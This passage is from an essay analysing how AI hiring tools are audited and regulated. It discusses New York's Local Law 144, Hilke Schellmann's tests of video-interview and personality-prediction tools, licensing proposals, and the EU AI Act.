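
Suppose a tool ignores the applications and advances 30% of applicants at random. Out of 400 men and 300 women, it will advance about 120 men and 90 women. The expected selection rates are equal, so the employer could publish an audit showing an impact ratio of about 1. But if 140 of the 700 applicants would do the job well, the tool will reject 98 of them on average.

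The same tool could fail the four-fifths test by chance. In a group of only 17 applicants, random selection would advance four or fewer about 39% of the time. If the highest selection rate for any group were 30%, the small group's ratio would then be below 0.8. A useless tool can therefore look fair or unfair in the audit, depending on chance and group size.

Federal guidelines on employee selection address validity. Charles Handler, who hosted the podcast and advises companies on hiring tests, said that an employer may lawfully use a test that disadvantages a group if the test is shown to be related to the job, and that New York's law has no such requirement. Schellmann replied that vendors who pass the four-fifths rule expect nobody to check anything else. She recalled a lawyer at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, telling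 her that the agency did not care whether a tool worked.

On *AI + Hiring*, a podcast by the law firm Orrick, Schellmann gave the example of an employer who asks every applicant which baseball team they support and hires only Mets fans. She said this would be legal as long as it did not discriminate by race or gender, even if the job had nothing to do with sport.

### Tests of the tools

Schellmann tried out several products herself. On myInterview, a video-interview platform, she set up a vacancy for an "office manager/researcher" and then applied for it. The software analysed the words and intonation of each answer and calculated how well the candidate matched the job. Selinger lists the results from her book:

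| Answers given | Match with the job |
|---|---|
| Normal answers for the advertised job | 83% |
| Answers suited to a job in journalism | 82% |
| "I love teamwork", repeated | 71% |
| A Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, read in German | 73% |
| The Wikipedia entry, read in Chinese by a graduate student | 80% |
| An AI-generated voice | 79% |

The Chinese reading scored only three points below a real interview in English, which is hard to explain if the tool measures suitability for the job. But these were only a handful of trials for one invented vacancy, and without real applicants' scores, nobody can tell whether 71% would have got a candidate through. Schellmann said in Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI that control your next job* (2024) that her tests "aren't exactly comprehensive or academic". The product may also have changed, since a sales representative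 later told Selinger that the company did not use voice analysis to infer traits such as enthusiasm.

Her trial of another tool, sold to companies hiring call-centre staff, is more damning. The tool scored her English competence at 8.5 out of 9 when she answered in English, and at 6 out of 9 when she read the encyclopedia entry in German. Speaking German is no evidence of competence in English, whereas a match score might reward confident delivery in any language. One trial is enough to show this fault, but not how often the tool misjudges real applicants.

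Schellmann was also the fourth of seven co-authors on a formal study, *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested whether Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from résumés and online profiles, gave the same person consistent scores. They did not examine whether personality predicts performance.

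The researchers submitted pairs of inputs that differed in one respect, such as the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text. A product passed only if its two sets of scores correlated at 0.90 or higher on every trait, without a significant shift up or down. The researchers took 0.90 from a standard work on psychological testing, which calls it the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals.

Both products passed when the researchers submitted the same input twice in quick succession, but failed when the researchers replaced a person's résumé with that person's LinkedIn profile. Only Crystal failed the comparison of file formats, and only Humantic AI failed when the researchers repeated a test after 31 days. Humantic AI also linked email addresses to LinkedIn profiles, sometimes the wrong ones, and then ignored the résumé without telling the user. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither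 product could be considered a valid test.

The standard was strict, because one unstable trait was enough for a product to fail a comparison. People may also present themselves differently on LinkedIn and in a résumé, but the vendors treated the two as interchangeable, so it was fair to expect consistent results from both. A longer version of the study, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), adds that several such systems use a personality test called DiSC, whose publisher warns against using it to screen job applicants.

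A tool must give stable results to be valid, but stability alone doesn't make it valid. For example, a tool could advance everyone whose phone number ends in 0, 1 or 2. It would select about 30% of every group and give the same answer every time, so it would do well in both a bias audit and a stability test. To find out that it doesn't work, someone would have to compare its choices with how well people later did the job.

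Stoyanovich cited the study when she asked DCWP to have auditors test both whether tools are biased and whether they work. The final rule, adopted three months later, contains no test of whether the tools work.

### Her proposals and those she cites

Schellmann's proposals appear in her book, several interviews and a 2021 opinion article that she co-signed. According to Keller, the article recommended that vendors tell candidates in advance how a tool would screen them, that the bill cover all automated hiring tools used in the city, and that the public see the audit results.

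The council adopted advance notice and published results but not the wider scope. Both adopted measures are forms of disclosure, which Schellmann called insufficient three years later. Stoyanovich also testified that the most prominent topic in readers' comments on the article was age discrimination, which the city's audits still don't have to cover.

In her own interviews, Schellmann has mostly asked for a different kind of transparency. She wants vendors to publish the technical reports that describe how they built and tested a product. She told Welcome to the Jungle that this should be a "minimum standard", and that some of the few reports available relied on small samples, such as college students in their twenties. On Orrick's podcast, she wished for a public database in which vendors would have to prove that their tools work. She also wanted companies to share their failures, because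 the employment lawyers who discover faults have usually signed non-disclosure agreements.

These ideas fit her doubts about disclosure. Applicants can do little with a technical report, but researchers can check its methods, lawyers can use it in court, and employers can decide not to buy the product.

Schellmann also told Quartz that large, independent civil society organisations should test hiring tools and build alternatives in the public interest. She described to Handler a non-profit group of journalists, sociologists and computer scientists that would test tools on large samples and publish its methods. It might also build an unbiased résumé screener and release the code for anyone to use. She also wanted to follow employees for five years and compare those the software recommended with those hired by traditional methods. By December 2024, no company had agreed to such a study.

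She prefers independent testers partly because she distrusts audits that vendors pay for. She compared them to the AAA ratings that agencies gave subprime mortgage investments while taking fees from the companies selling them. She said one early audit of a hiring tool had the vendor's employees among its authors, and another never examined the algorithm. Local Law 144's independence rules still allow the audited company to choose and pay the auditor.

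The most ambitious proposal associated with Schellmann comes from Frank Pasquale, a law professor she cites in *The Algorithm*. He wants the EEOC to run "double or triple-blind tests" on every AI hiring tool before vendors can sell it, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines. Schellmann seems less sure. In the podcast with Handler, she attributed the proposal to license tools in advance to "some people" and doubted that the government was suited to the work or wanted to do it.

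### The European model

Schellmann told SHRM that the European Union treats hiring as a "high-stakes" area and that the United States needed "that attitude". She was referring to the EU's AI Act, which had not yet passed. The Act's text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, including software that places targeted job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates.

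This covers more than New York's definition. For example, the European Commission considers a tool that searches job boards and CV databases to give recruiters a shortlist to be high-risk, because it materially influences the outcome. New York's law appears not to cover software that searches for people who have not yet applied.

According to the European Commission, vendors must assess and reduce a high-risk system's risks before selling it, use high-quality data, keep logs and documentation, provide for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust. The accuracy requirement comes closer to requiring validity than anything in Local Law 144. But a tool might accurately reproduce recruiters' past choices without predicting who will do the job well.

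None of this applies to hiring tools yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date, sixteen months later than first planned. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 caused the delay, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission explained in *Scope and objectives* that Europe's standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards companies need to comply.

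The European system will also lack the outside audits and published results that New York already requires. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own product, although the Commission may change this later. Guru Sethupathy of FairNow told SHRM that the EU does not ask companies to publish audit results. Someone who objects to vendors paying for audits can hardly be satisfied with vendors assessing their own tools. But Schellmann praised the EU's attitude to hiring and did not comment on its testing procedure.

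Employers in Europe will have to tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, under a provision that activeMind.legal reproduces. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator, also describes a right for people seriously affected by a decision to get a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This explanation resembles the second of Stoyanovich's labels.

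| | Local Law 144 | Ideas Schellmann proposed or co-signed | Pasquale's licensing | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement | All automated hiring tools used in the city | All AI hiring tools | AI used to recruit or select people |
| Who tests | Independent auditor | Vendors and non-profit groups | EEOC | Vendor |
| What they test | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Bias and validity | Fairness and reliability | Risks, data quality, accuracy and robustness |
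| When | Within the year before use | No fixed schedule; some studies over years | Before sale | Before sale and after substantial changes |
| What is public | Audit summary | Audit results and technical reports | Not specified | No audit results |
| Consequence of a bad result | None under this law | Public pressure | No licence to sell | No lawful sale until the vendor complies |

Schellmann's own ideas include no pass mark or penalty, so a vendor could go on selling a tool even after a non-profit group had proved it useless. Pasquale's is the only American option in the table that would keep a failed product off the market.

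### Objections

Selinger calls Pasquale's plan "bold but impractical". Vendors constantly update their models, so approvals would soon be out of date and vendors would have to resubmit their tools at least once a year. The government would also need a large, expensive workforce, which he thinks is politically very unlikely.

Frequent updates are a manageable problem. Local Law 144 already requires a new audit each year, and the AI Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after its sale, changes that the vendor planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The cost of testing is a more serious problem, though the EEOC could charge vendors for the tests if Congress allowed it.

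A more serious difficulty is that testing validity requires data on how people performed after they were hired, while testing for bias requires only the tool's decisions. Collecting that data can take years, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. The employer would also have to hire some people the tool had rejected, as Schellmann has suggested, to find out whether the tool was wrong about them.

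The answer may also differ by job. Schellmann asked on Orrick's podcast whether all call-centre jobs are really the same. A regulator could hardly test a general-purpose résumé screener for every job an employer might use it for. It would also have to decide how much validity is enough. Handler said that a test that explains 20% of the variation in job performance, a correlation of about 0.45, is already a triumph in his field. Regulators could more easily reject tools that fail basic checks, such as those that score German as English, than certify that the rest work.

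Others wanted a moratorium on these tools. In April 2021, Albert Fox Cahn and Justin Sherman of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project argued in a Fast Company article, *We don't need weak laws governing AI in hiring*, that a bad audit law would be worse than none because it would create a false sense of accountability. They wrote that nobody knew whether the audits worked, while software vendors and auditing firms stood to make millions. Under the moratorium they called for, employers would go back to manual methods until the city had rules that worked.

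The audits published since then, with their missing data and random test scores, support much of this warning. Schellmann shares the distrust of audits but opposes a return to purely human hiring. She told Orrick that recruiters favour people who come from the same town or attended the same school, and that no team of humans could read the millions of applications some companies receive. But she also said that one faulty algorithm can harm far more people than one biased manager, which is a reason to halt at least the worst products. Selinger would ban tools that analyse faces or tone of voice and regulate the rest. The EU has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025.

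Emily Dickens, SHRM's head of public affairs, warned that a "disjointed set of rules" could keep small and mid-size businesses from using valuable tools. This is a better argument against Local Law 144 than against most of what Schellmann proposes, because the city's law leaves the work of compliance to each employer. If the vendor had to publish its evidence, or a public body tested the product before sale, much of that work would be done once for all customers. Small firms without a psychologist or a lawyer on staff would benefit most, although vendors would probably pass on the cost.
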